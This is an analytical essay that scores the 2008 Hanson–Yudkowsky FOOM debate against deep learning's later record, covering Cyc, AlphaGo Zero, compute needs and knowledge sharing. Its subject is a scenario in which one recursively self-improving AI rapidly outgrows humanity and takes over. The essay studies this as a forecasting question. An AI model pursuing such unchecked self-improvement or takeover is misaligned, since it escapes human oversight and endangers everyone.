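# The Hanson–Yudkowsky FOOM debate, judged by later AI progress

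## What Hanson and Yudkowsky claimed, and how others have scored them

The Hanson–Yudkowsky FOOM debate was a public argument about whether one AI project could improve its own system so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world, or whether gains in AI would spread through the whole economy as they occurred. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, held most of the debate in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. They debated again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded as the Singularity Institute, published the posts, the live debate and later summaries by each man as a book of some 700 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

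The event Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about has not yet happened. But both also made many claims about how AI would develop beforehand, and a good number of these can now be checked against the progress of deep learning (training large neural networks on large amounts of data). People who disagree about the dangers of AI still cite the debate as evidence of whose judgment to trust.

### Two pictures of the same revolution

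Yudkowsky used the word FOOM for an increase in AI capability that would be both fast, taking weeks or even hours, and local, leaving one AI far smarter than anything else around. That AI could quickly produce technology that humans would need decades to develop, probably including molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom.

His argument for this began with a claim about intelligence. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn (2023) pieced that claim together from scattered passages of the book. Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends mainly on architecture, meaning a thinking system's basic design rather than what it knows, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. He thought few of these insights were missing. At one point he said about ten, and at another perhaps only one or two important ones, so one team might find them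 all. In the scenario he tended to picture, "a brain in a box in a basement," a group of programmers much like the AI groups of the day adds some insights of its own to the published ones and writes an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI then improves itself, and each gain helps it find the next. Because this recursive self-improvement happens inside one system, outsiders get little of the benefit.

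Yudkowsky was not describing somebody else's project. In 2006 the Singularity Institute's website was asking for money to build a self-improving AI.

Why believe that so few insights would do? The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, picked out the main reasons in the book:

- A person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte.
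- The brain, going by the principles that neuroscientists have worked out, does not look very complicated next to a computer operating system.
- Humans and chimpanzees differ by what Yudkowsky took to be a small improvement in architecture, and chimpanzees are not even in the running in any branch of science.
- Natural selection is a simple procedure, and it produced the human mind anyway.

Garfinkel thought these arguments far too weak to support the conclusion. Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on the size of the jump, and Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week once the AI had nanotechnology. The genome argument shows that a compact specification can produce a mind. But it is little evidence of how hard that specification is to find or how much the mind must learn afterwards, and the dispute with Hanson depended on those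 two questions.

Hanson expected AI to develop the way other technologies have. He wrote that most tools need "thousands of small insights" on top of the few key ones, and that these pile up across a large community of builders and users. He thought the sizes of insights followed something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large, and that powerful insights about architecture in particular were rare. On this view, a mind's power comes mostly from content, his word for the accumulated knowledge, skills and detail held within an architecture. He argued at Jane Street that if some people with better-designed brains were put in a forest and cut off from everyone else, the rest of us would still outcompete them, because we have the whole stock of culture to draw on. He thought no single project could rebuild that stock alone. He expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy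 to trade improvements and speed up together, which Yudkowsky, summarizing Hanson's view, called a "collective FOOM."

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander (2022) compares Hanson's picture to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railroads. The comparison is fair, but it can make Hanson seem to expect slower change than he did. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later read a 1998 essay of Hanson's as allowing a real possibility of a jump to an economy that doubles every month.

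Both men expected machine intelligence to transform the world, probably this century, but neither would name a date. Yudkowsky said, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either." Hanson thought it slightly more likely that whole-brain emulation, a scanned human brain run as software, would arrive before hand-coded AI.

### The dispute over method

They also disagreed, at length, about how anyone could know such things. Hanson's rule was to rely only on abstractions that had already made successful predictions. He argued that a theory that merely fits the past is suspect, because people cannot tell whether they have explained old facts or bent the theory to match them. Economic ideas about innovation, trade and competition had passed his test, so he used those. Yudkowsky drew instead on evolution and the structure of minds. He considered what changed between chimpanzees and humans,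 how much brain size had to do with it, and what natural selection could and could not do.

1a3orn thinks the debate is evidence for Hanson's rule. Yudkowsky's expectations about computing power, which he drew from evolution and skull sizes, were mostly wrong. Hanson used economic theory to predict that AI systems would grow more alike and that advances in one would help its competitors, and 1a3orn counts both predictions as successes.

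That is a small sample, and Hanson made at least one badly wrong forecast with a method that looks just as cautious. To estimate how far off human-level AI was, he asked people in various fields how far they had come toward human level and whether progress was speeding up. His forecast was about 300 years. Christiano called the method crazy in a comment under a post by Jotto999 (2022), *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. One of Hanson's respondents, Melanie Mitchell, had put progress toward human-level analogical reasoning at 5% in twenty years. Christiano gave a then-current OpenAI model ten letter-string puzzles of the kind Mitchell had worked on, and it got nine right. Hanson's rule can keep forecasters away from untested theories, but it doesn't help them choose among familiar methods, and extrapolating from expert reports is one of those.

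### 1a3orn's scorecard

1a3orn has made the most systematic attempt to score the two men's claims. Reviews of a public figure's predictions usually suffer from cherry-picking, so 1a3orn used only claims from the 2013 book on which strong evidence had arrived in the fifteen years or so since 2008, and mostly kept to those that one of the men had affirmed more than once. For each claim, 1a3orn asked whether the following years would have surprised someone who believed Hanson more or less than someone who believed Yudkowsky.

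Five claims seemed fairly easy for 1a3orn to judge. Two went to Yudkowsky, that Cyc (Douglas Lenat's project to enter common sense into a computer by hand) was a dead end and that AI would come before brain emulations. Three went to Hanson, on whether AIs could exchange what they had learned, whether improvements in one project would help others, and how much computing power would matter. 1a3orn found the original statements on two further topics, the value of human knowledge and the power of simple designs, too unclear to score. Overall, 1a3orn concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better," but considered anything from a draw to a large win for Hanson defensible.

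The surprise test can be made exact when forecasters state probabilities. If someone gave an event probability *p* and it happens, their surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. Whoever has the lower total surprise over a list of independent events made the better forecasts. Suppose a follower of Hanson had given AI a 45% chance of arriving before emulations, and a follower of Yudkowsky 70%. If AI comes first, Hanson's follower is only about 0.6 bits worse off. If one of them had given 5% to what happened on another claim and the other 50%, the gap would be 3.3 bits, so one confident miss counts about as much as five misses like the first.

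Hanson and Yudkowsky seldom gave such numbers. 1a3orn had to judge each man's confidence from his tone and adjusted for it, treating the point about emulations as minor because both had spread their expectations so widely. But a count of three claims to two carries very little information by itself. Two of Hanson's three are also closely related, since 1a3orn describes the question about sharing improvements as a mirror of the one about sharing knowledge, and counting them as one claim would make the score a tie.

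### Other verdicts

Yudkowsky thinks history has favored his views over Hanson's. He said so in a 2021 discussion with Christiano, and in an exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which 1a3orn quotes, he put reality "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer." In his account, Hanson doubted that general systems would come easily, Yudkowsky argued that they would, and systems such as GPT-3 then turned out simpler and more general than even Yudkowsky had expected.

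The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo backed Yudkowsky in the comments on Jotto999's post. He recalled that ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had been at the end of the spectrum that thought AI was very important and coming sooner than people thought. Kokotajlo said it now looked unlikely that emulations would come first, or that general AI would be a pile of specialized modules from different subcontractors, "like an f-35 fighter jet."

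Garfinkel, by contrast, judged that Hanson's emphasis on computing power and data fitted the last decade better. Yudkowsky had forecast that a small program on modest hardware would abruptly multiply the world's output, and Garfinkel thought this would very likely prove false. He also suspected that Yudkowsky had been describing the AI of 2008, when people improved a system by writing better code and training played a smaller part. Garfinkel called his examples, which he chose to show that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, "cherry-picked," and he saw around a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post.

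Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, replied that he was amazed anyone could see the past decade as a strong vindication of Hanson. He argued that deep learning consists of very simple, generic designs, a few dozen lines of code, that take over whole subfields, whereas Hanson had favored separate models that experts build problem by problem. Gwern's description only partly matches what Yudkowsky had predicted, because it also includes vastly more computing power, which Yudkowsky repeatedly said in the book AI would not need. Garfinkel answered that he did not want to defend Hanson's performance as great, and he named Cyc and Hanson's faith in many separate modules as errors. He maintained only that Hanson had been more accurate than Yudkowsky on computing power and content.

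Another critic of the post gave both men "a ton of points" for seeing the importance of AI so early, but would have taken more points off Hanson, and cited Christiano in support. Christiano then clarified that his harsh criticism had been of Hanson's timelines, and that he mostly agreed with Garfinkel on whether progress would be gradual and widely spread.

Christiano's verdict is the most useful because he says which points each man won. In 2022, under Jotto999's post, he said Yudkowsky had clearly won on overall optimism about AI and had done well in expecting general methods rather than field-by-field engineering. But he denied that Yudkowsky was unambiguously ahead, because the debate had been about a small group taking over the world. By then the open question was whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion, which he considered a very different question. A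 year later, in the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he listed the points he was ready to judge. He thought Yudkowsky was basically right about short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson about the importance of computing power, massive capital investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. On each of these points, he thought the other man had been "clearly super wrong". He considered it reasonable to put off judgment on most of the rest, since so much would change before any intelligence explosion.

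Yudkowsky has described an axis with himself at one end and Hanson at the other. One LessWrong commenter objected that deep learning is mostly orthogonal to this axis and contradicts both men's models in different ways. Yudkowsky has conceded part of this, writing that abilities "started scaling a whole lot without self-improvement" and that he had not foreseen it. On generality, then, events went further in his direction than he had predicted. But self-improvement, the mechanism he had put at the center of FOOM, played no part in those gains. Hanson, who had hoped for great things from hand-entered knowledge, had not described what happened either.

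### Can claims like these be scored?

A year before 1a3orn's review, Zack M. Davis objected to this kind of exercise in the comments on Jotto999's post. Davis argued that looking back at what two people said and judging whose worldview made events less surprising does not establish a track record, because someone who can rationalize a worldview can, with little more effort, rationalize why events were unsurprising under it.

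The individual calls partly support Davis. 1a3orn named Hanson "the clear winner" on whether AIs could exchange what they had learned, but Christiano, in the comments, gave the same claim to Yudkowsky. Changing that one call turns 1a3orn's count from three to two for Hanson into three to two for Yudkowsky, and 1a3orn had listed the claim among the easy ones. The choice of which claims to score matters about as much. 1a3orn's list omits short timelines, one of the two points Christiano most confidently credits to Yudkowsky.

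Some of the difficulty in scoring the debate comes from how vague the original statements were. Another commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* complained that 1a3orn had read Hanson out of context. Hanson admired Cyc and expected each skill to need its own engineering, the commenter argued, so he would have predicted that deep learning could not work and should get no credit for its success. 1a3orn answered that the review had already counted Cyc against Hanson, and that the wider point about skills was too loosely stated to score. When a further critic disputed the reading of the argument over big and small insights, 1a3orn split the argument into several versions. Hanson looked right if the claim was that many people in many places would make the improvements, and Yudkowsky if it was that the finished AI would have an elegant design. "I kinda think Hanson and Yudkowsky are also confused,"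 1a3orn added. Christiano has also said that neither man got at all concrete about how fast the change would be.

Memory is no more reliable. After rereading the book, 1a3orn was convinced that the positions people remember from it differ from the ones Hanson and Yudkowsky took. A search of the text for one argument that Yudkowsky recalled making there found nothing. 1a3orn also skimmed parts of the book, and said that missed statements were the most likely source of serious error in the review.

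A later reviewer of 1a3orn's post drew the harshest conclusion, suggesting that writing things readers will later take for correct predictions is an astrologer's skill and differs from forecasting. The reviewer wrote that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still argue over how it turned out after its time has passed.

That seems about right for the exchange of learned content and for the question of big versus small insights, but it is too harsh as a judgment on the whole book. 1a3orn, Garfinkel and Davis, who are not all on the same side, all count Cyc as a point against Hanson. 1a3orn, Garfinkel and Christiano all say he was right about computing power, although some commenters dispute this. Claims fare better when they concern something outsiders can look up or count.

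The size of AI teams is one example. In a comment on Jotto999's post, Oliver Habryka, who helps build LessWrong, challenged Christiano's dismissal of the small group in the basement. Habryka estimated that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at GPT-3, and that nine well-chosen ones might have gone 80% as fast. Christiano replied that neither model came anywhere near taking over the world and that the projects were growing quickly. He also complained that such discussions get nowhere unless people make predictions. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names in OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka agreed that this was "definitely counterevidence" and said he had already moved away from the small-team view over the past year, though he still expected some groups of that size to stay within twelve months of the frontier.

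## Hand-coded facts, human text and simple designs

Hanson's clearest mistake about what a general AI would be made of was his support for Cyc, which came from trusting Douglas Lenat's experience. In the 1980s Lenat wrote Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that programs learn slowly because they know so little. So in 1984 he started Cyc, in which people would enter common sense by hand until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Yudkowsky called this "wasting his life." Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible and praised Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration." He expected serious AI projects to import its contents even if they used some other design. He also argued that if architecture was overrated, a FOOM driven by better architecture was less likely.

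### Cyc and the random symbols

Cyc stores a fact such as "Bob works as an engineer" as a relation between named items, and an inference engine draws conclusions from many such relations. Yudkowsky objected that the meaning came from the human reading the names. According to 1a3orn, Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play exactly as before. Cyc might keep a real grasp of the word "four" and could still check simple sets of axioms for consistency, but he thought the rest was "bogus."

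One reader of Hanson's post had a good answer. Without its names, "the cat is on the mat" could just as well be about a dog under a sofa, but a large system will mention the same symbol many times, perhaps in a statement about the shape of the cat's pupils, and each mention rules out some readings. With enough statements, only one reading may be left. Language models have since made this look like the better view of symbols in general. They receive text as tokens whose numbers are as arbitrary as Yudkowsky's random symbols, yet they learn enough from how the tokens occur together to write programs that run. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc understood very little, but too quick to suggest that relations among bare symbols could hardly amount to knowledge.

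Hanson also made a sharper prediction in that thread, that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing, since Cyc is more structured and easier to parse. Another reader asked whether Yudkowsky really imagined an AI that ignored curated databases and went "straight to reading Wikipedia's tagsoup," then Google Books and the open web. Developers later trained language models in more or less that way. In the comments on Jotto999's post, Davis called Hanson's prediction pretty clearly falsified. He thought the same evidence counted against Hanson's claim that getting human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture" was "pure fantasy."

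1a3orn called Yudkowsky "obviously right" about Cyc. By 2011 Hanson had partly retreated, writing that Cyc might not have enough content yet, or that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format. 1a3orn's best defense of Cyc was that it still had customers and that people can audit its reasoning, which is harder with deep learning.

The project's own forecasts did no better. Lenat (1995) had very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years. In 2016 a new company, Lucid, was selling the technology, and according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), it was helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Lenat died in August 2023, still hoping to combine Cyc with language models, according to Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI*. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Yuxi Liu (2025) put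 the project's totals at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and concluded that it had failed.

*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) takes up Lenat's old goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose store of knowledge. Knees (2026), in *Linas Labor*, a newsletter of the German business daily Handelsblatt, suggested that Lenat's rules might be the key to more accurate models. Hand-entered facts would then supplement systems that had already learned from text, which reverses the order Hanson expected. Lenat and a colleague could still be right that the bottleneck in AI was content, as they wrote in 1993, even if they were wrong that people would have to type it in.

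### Emulations and the estimate of centuries

In 2023, 1a3orn agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would arrive before whole-brain emulation, because AI seemed well on its way and emulations looked as distant as they had in 2008. Christiano had written a year earlier that the question wasn't settled but that the signs clearly pointed to AI coming first.

Neuroscientists have since made progress on small brains. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. An emulation would also need data on how each cell behaves and how the connections change with learning, which a wiring diagram doesn't record. Nobody has run a human brain as software, while general-purpose AI is in daily use around the world, and this counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favor.

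Hanson did much worse on timing. In October 2017 he wrote that AI had often progressed quickly in narrow fields but slowly on average across all fields, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. Such estimates extrapolate from researchers' reports of progress in their own fields. If they report covering 5% of the distance to human level in twenty years, the whole distance takes 400 years at a constant pace, or 200 years if they report 10%, as Murray Shanahan did for knowledge representation. In the comments on Jotto999's post, Christiano complained that the same people would now give much higher percentages.

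Nine years after Hanson's remark, a single model can write working software, translate between dozens of languages and contribute to new mathematics. Hanson was talking about systems as broad as the world economy, and these models can't yet do everything people are paid to do, so strictly speaking nobody has refuted him. But anyone who had planned around "centuries" would have been very surprised by the progress since. The weak step in his argument was assuming a constant pace. His respondents were judging how far their own methods had come, and a method from outside most of their fields then overtook those methods.

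### AlphaGo Zero

Hanson's remark about centuries came in an argument over AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Google DeepMind had just announced. Earlier versions of AlphaGo learned first from the games of human experts, but AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and random play. Its single neural network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who is winning. A search procedure uses those numbers to explore continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The network is then trained to predict the search's moves and the game's result. This makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. After three days of playing against itself, the program was superhuman. It played on four of Google's TPUs, chips built for neural networks, although training took many more machines.

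In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) thought AlphaGo Zero favored his view over Hanson's for three reasons. First, the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger, although accumulated knowledge, as he read Hanson, was supposed to be the main barrier to rapid gains. Second, one lab had pulled ahead with a simple design, without buying specialized parts from other companies. Third, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to far beyond human level in about two years, without recursive self-improvement. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM."

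Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He explained that reality "held a more extreme position than I did" on the axis between him and Hanson. This is a fair point about the direction of his error, but he still misjudged the speed, which suggests that he could not use his model of intelligence to predict how fast a given system would improve. Hanson did not bet, so we can't tell how much more he would have lost.

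Hanson replied on LessWrong on October 22, 2017, in a post titled *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* He said the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the whole world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He argued that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression for prediction. But software engineers solve most real problems by combining such tools, and managing the resulting complexity becomes the main difficulty. He considered AlphaGo Zero another of these tools and saw no sign that it was close to the last one needed.

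Several readers thought Hanson was dismissing real evidence. He answered with an analogy to terrorism. A big attack is evidence that attacks are getting worse, but every quiet day is slight evidence that they aren't, so the whole record may favor neither view. Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky's view gave a 20% chance of a major new general tool in any year, and Hanson's gave 10%. A year with a discovery favors Yudkowsky by a factor of 2. A quiet year favors Hanson by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so six quiet years cancel one discovery. The argument is sound, but it helps Hanson only if those quiet years occur.

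### A test for simple designs

A commenter asked what evidence would convince Hanson, or anyone who agreed with him, that FOOM was likely. A reader who leaned toward Hanson offered two things: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and homogeneous after all, and a long record of AI systems growing steadily more capable while staying just as simple. Hanson appears to have replied that this was a reasonable statement of the most relevant kind of evidence. Even if the reply wasn't his, the test follows from his post, where he suggested looking at how complex the strongest and broadest systems are.

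We now have almost a decade of data from language models. Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's post in 2020 and commented that much of it applied to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. A standard design with a lot of compute was beating specialized algorithms without further training on the task, and a year later it got substantially better because OpenAI made it bigger. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many adjustable parameters as GPT-2 and nearly the same architecture. This is the pattern the reader had described, if complexity means the length of the program that defines and trains the network.

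The trouble is that the program is only part of the system. Another commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that if training data counts for nothing, one could call a programming language's interpreter "the program" and everything anybody writes in it "data." A fairer measure would be something like

C = L(program) + L(outside data),

where L is the length of the shortest description and outside data means whatever the system didn't generate for itself. For AlphaGo Zero, the second term is little more than the rules of Go. For GPT-3 it is hundreds of billions of words and word fragments of human writing, and for later models it is many times that. By the first term alone, the history of language models favors Yudkowsky. With both terms, capability and complexity rose together, and nearly all the added complexity was content.

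Developers have also built more around the network since GPT-3. They train models further on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers, let them work longer on hard questions, and give them tools and software that coordinates several copies. People still write some of the detail by hand. Google announced that a few dozen AI subagents had built an operating system from a single prompt, then disclosed that the prompt had grown to "many thousands of lines." The record since about 2022 fits the reader's test less neatly than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did. Still, developers use the same network for every skill, rather than the separate, hand-engineered modules that Hanson's picture of software suggested.

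### Human knowledge as raw material

In the debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about content mostly through human evolution. Yudkowsky credited architecture for humans' lead over other species, while Hanson credited language and the culture it let people accumulate. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero post, had moved toward Hanson's view after reading Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*. Henrich reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of an IQ-like test and do better only on social learning. McCluskey asked why, if humans have a large advantage in general intelligence, it is so hard to see at age three.

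AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence against the importance of culture than it looks, because everything needed to learn Go is on the board. Another commenter noted that somebody who has never been to China can only know about it from other people, and that a general AI will be in the same position. Even within Go, the program's efficiency depends on whether it is compared with humanity or with one player. A third commenter estimated that humanity had played about 5 trillion games, against AlphaGo Zero's 5 million, which makes the program a million times more efficient than civilization. The same estimate gives a keen player about 44,000 games in a lifetime, so the program needed over a hundred lifetimes of play. Experienced players objected that people learn mostly by studying problems and discussing games.

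1a3orn did not name a winner on human content but leaned toward Hanson if language models matter more than AlphaGo Zero for general intelligence. GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written, and Google's PaLM 2 paper credited 18 people for work on data, more than for architecture. 1a3orn added that the programs that later mastered the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 had needed human data to get started. That is true of DeepMind's StarCraft program, but OpenAI trained its Dota players by self-play from random weights. Christiano judged Hanson right on the whole topic, because the most useful systems relied so heavily on imitating human experts and "mostly don't make new knowledge themselves."

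Christiano wrote that in 2023, and the second half is now outdated. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that had learned to reason without any worked examples. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems, software checked its answers, and training made the steps behind the correct ones more likely. Its score on a competition for strong American high school students rose from about 16% to 71%. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Mathematics shares the feature that made Go easy to learn alone, because a computer can check a formal proof as reliably as it can score a finished game.

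But R1-Zero started from a model already trained on trillions of tokens of mostly human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from nothing. Reinforcement learning then took R1-Zero beyond the examples people had written, and its successors have found mathematical results that people didn't know. So Hanson was right that a general AI would need the stock of human knowledge, but wrong about how hard that knowledge would be to acquire.

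Yudkowsky had written down the assumption that Hanson would need. Its two main parts were that the world is full of facts which even very fast thinkers find hard to discover, and that AIs cannot quickly absorb what humans have already discovered. He called it "world-wrecking," meaning that the world ends if it is false, and asked people to watch for evidence. The second part has proved false for written knowledge, because an AI can take in more text in a few months of training than any human could read in thousands of years. The first part is still open. A computer can check proofs and programs, but a new drug has to be tested in patients, and even a fast thinker has to wait for the results.

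It is also unclear how long human text will remain the main source of improvement. A commenter on the 2026 LessWrong post *A slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing* disputed the view that the "mostly-pretraining" era was over, citing Anthropic's Mythos, which had apparently improved mostly by having more parameters. The commenter expected high-quality text to run out by 2028, or perhaps 2030. If that's right, models will depend more on what they can discover themselves, and the unresolved half of Yudkowsky's assumption will matter much more.

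### A few insights or thousands

Hanson opened *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the gains to itself until it can take over most industries. He thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Then he lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even traveling through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because he already had most of the key insights but lacked the thousands of small ones. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He cared about how quickly a system's output feeds back into the system itself, and better office software barely changes its users' brains.

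In another early post, Hanson wrote that competitors differ more in quality when quality is lumpy, meaning that it depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. A single winner would therefore be more likely if only a few insights were missing.

Yudkowsky later claimed that he had argued for general architectures. He recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex," and still design cars. 1a3orn searched the book for "car," "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. The book does contain Yudkowsky's claim that human-level work in a field like biology research would take a mind able to learn many other jobs too. This is a prediction of breadth, and it doesn't imply that the design will be simple. A small number of insights doesn't imply that either. 1a3orn observed that a few principles are enough to explain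 how to steer a rocket, but rockets are complicated.

1a3orn thought the world looked much more like Hanson's view of how the work would get done than Yudkowsky's, and cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A critic in the comments disagreed, arguing that the key idea of the transformer, the design behind these models, was very simple, and that GPT-4 seemed to differ from GPT-3 mainly in compute and in the engineering needed to use it. The critic added that the first system to reach a new level is often full of hacks, which people remove as they come to understand it. The critic was willing to bet that within two or three years some system would match GPT-4's performance and compute efficiency with extremely simple source code and at most two new insights.

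Meta came close to proving the critic right in about a year. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version performed comparably to GPT-4 on many tasks and used a standard transformer with minor changes. It is hard to check whether the model was as efficient as GPT-4, because OpenAI never published how much compute GPT-4 took. But Meta attributed its gains mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale, so Llama 3.1 supports the critic on simple design and Hanson on content.

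Yudkowsky's estimate of about ten insights holds up better for explaining current models than for building them. A textbook could explain the main ideas in a few chapters. But those ideas came from several organizations over many years, and each group had to do a great deal of unglamorous work on data and engineering before its idea produced results. A team in a basement in 2008 that had the same short list of ideas would still have had most of that work ahead of it.

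## Computing power, shared improvements and the speed of progress

Yudkowsky thought a team in a basement might need only an ordinary computer. His "rough estimate" was that a 2008 desktop could probably run a mind about as smart as a human, and that a 1996 desktop might too. If so, an AI could become far smarter overnight just by finding better algorithms. An AI that needs more hardware has to buy, rent or steal it, which takes time and gives other people a chance to notice.

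### Compute or algorithms

Yudkowsky considered the size of human brains, about four times that of chimpanzee brains, weak evidence for the value of hardware, because he thought most of the differences between the species were algorithmic. Hanson wrote less about compute, but he argued that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously," and that recent successes owed little to new architecture.

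In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn based the case for Hanson on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of test images, against about 26% for the runner-up. Its main methods already existed. Its creators' advantage was code that ran on graphics chips (GPUs), which let them train a much bigger network in about a week. By 1a3orn's account, the compute used in machine learning runs then doubled every six months until 2020, growing by a factor of about 65,000 in eight years.

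Max H, a commenter on 1a3orn's post, thought that researchers' time had been scarcer than chips. Max H expected that if someone sent a large stock of today's AI chips back to 2008, people would still need many years to reach GPT-3, because they would have to think of the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. But if someone sent back the recipe for a small working language model such as GPT-J, Max H thought people could wire together the GPUs of the day and have it running in under a year.

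The arithmetic roughly supports this. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² operations. IBM's Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, could do about 10¹⁵ a second, so it would have needed five or six months at full speed. The right ideas would therefore have saved the world many years, but Roadrunner cost around $100 million, so a basement team that had those ideas still couldn't have used them.

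Yudkowsky estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but most of 1a3orn's evidence concerns training. A language model with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations for each token it writes and 6N for each token it learns from. The smallest Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. A good 2008 desktop, performing perhaps 50 billion operations a second, might have written a word or two a second with a compressed copy of the model, but training the model would have taken it over 400,000 years. That model is nowhere near as smart as a human, but small models keep improving, and Yudkowsky could still turn out to be right about what running a mind requires. He was badly wrong about training, at least for every method found so far.

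Yudkowsky has since attributed the huge spending on compute to researchers' cognitive limits rather than to basic facts about computer science. Researchers do keep finding ways to need less compute, which lends his explanation some support. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures software progress by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* cited an Epoch estimate of about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put it at about sixfold. If sixfold gains continued for a little over seven years and worked equally well on small machines, a 2008 desktop could then do that 400,000-year training run in one year.

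Algorithmic improvements may not work as well on small machines. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments by Gundlach and colleagues comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. At about 10¹⁵ training operations, switching to the transformer was equivalent to having 6 times the compute. At 10¹⁷ it was equivalent to 28 times, and by extrapolation to 91 times at the scale at which Google introduced the transformer in 2017. The gain grows roughly with the cube root of compute, so an AI that invented the transformer on a small computer would have gotten only a small part of the benefit until it had a bigger computer.

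It is unclear how far this holds for newer methods. An online comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six changes and left out many others used in recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also points out that an outsider would record some algorithmic work as growth in compute, such as the hard work engineers do just to keep ever larger groups of chips busy.

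In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This shifts the evidence toward Yudkowsky, but it doesn't support his claim about a desktop computer, since the Roadrunner supercomputer would need about 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and an AI doing research would need it too.

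### Sharing what AIs have learned

If AIs can easily exchange knowledge, it's harder for one to leave the others behind. Yudkowsky thought exchange would be difficult. The AI projects he saw in 2008 all had different architectures, and he expected even two AIs with the same architecture to have difficulty. If both saw an apple for the first time and each formed its own concepts about it, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language." Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then converge, as cars did after some early ones ran on steam. He argued that sharing would become easier once AI designs converged too.

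AI designs did converge on neural networks, and largely on the transformer. 1a3orn added that developers routinely reuse what one network has learned about text or images in another, and that people merge two image generators by averaging their weights, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns.

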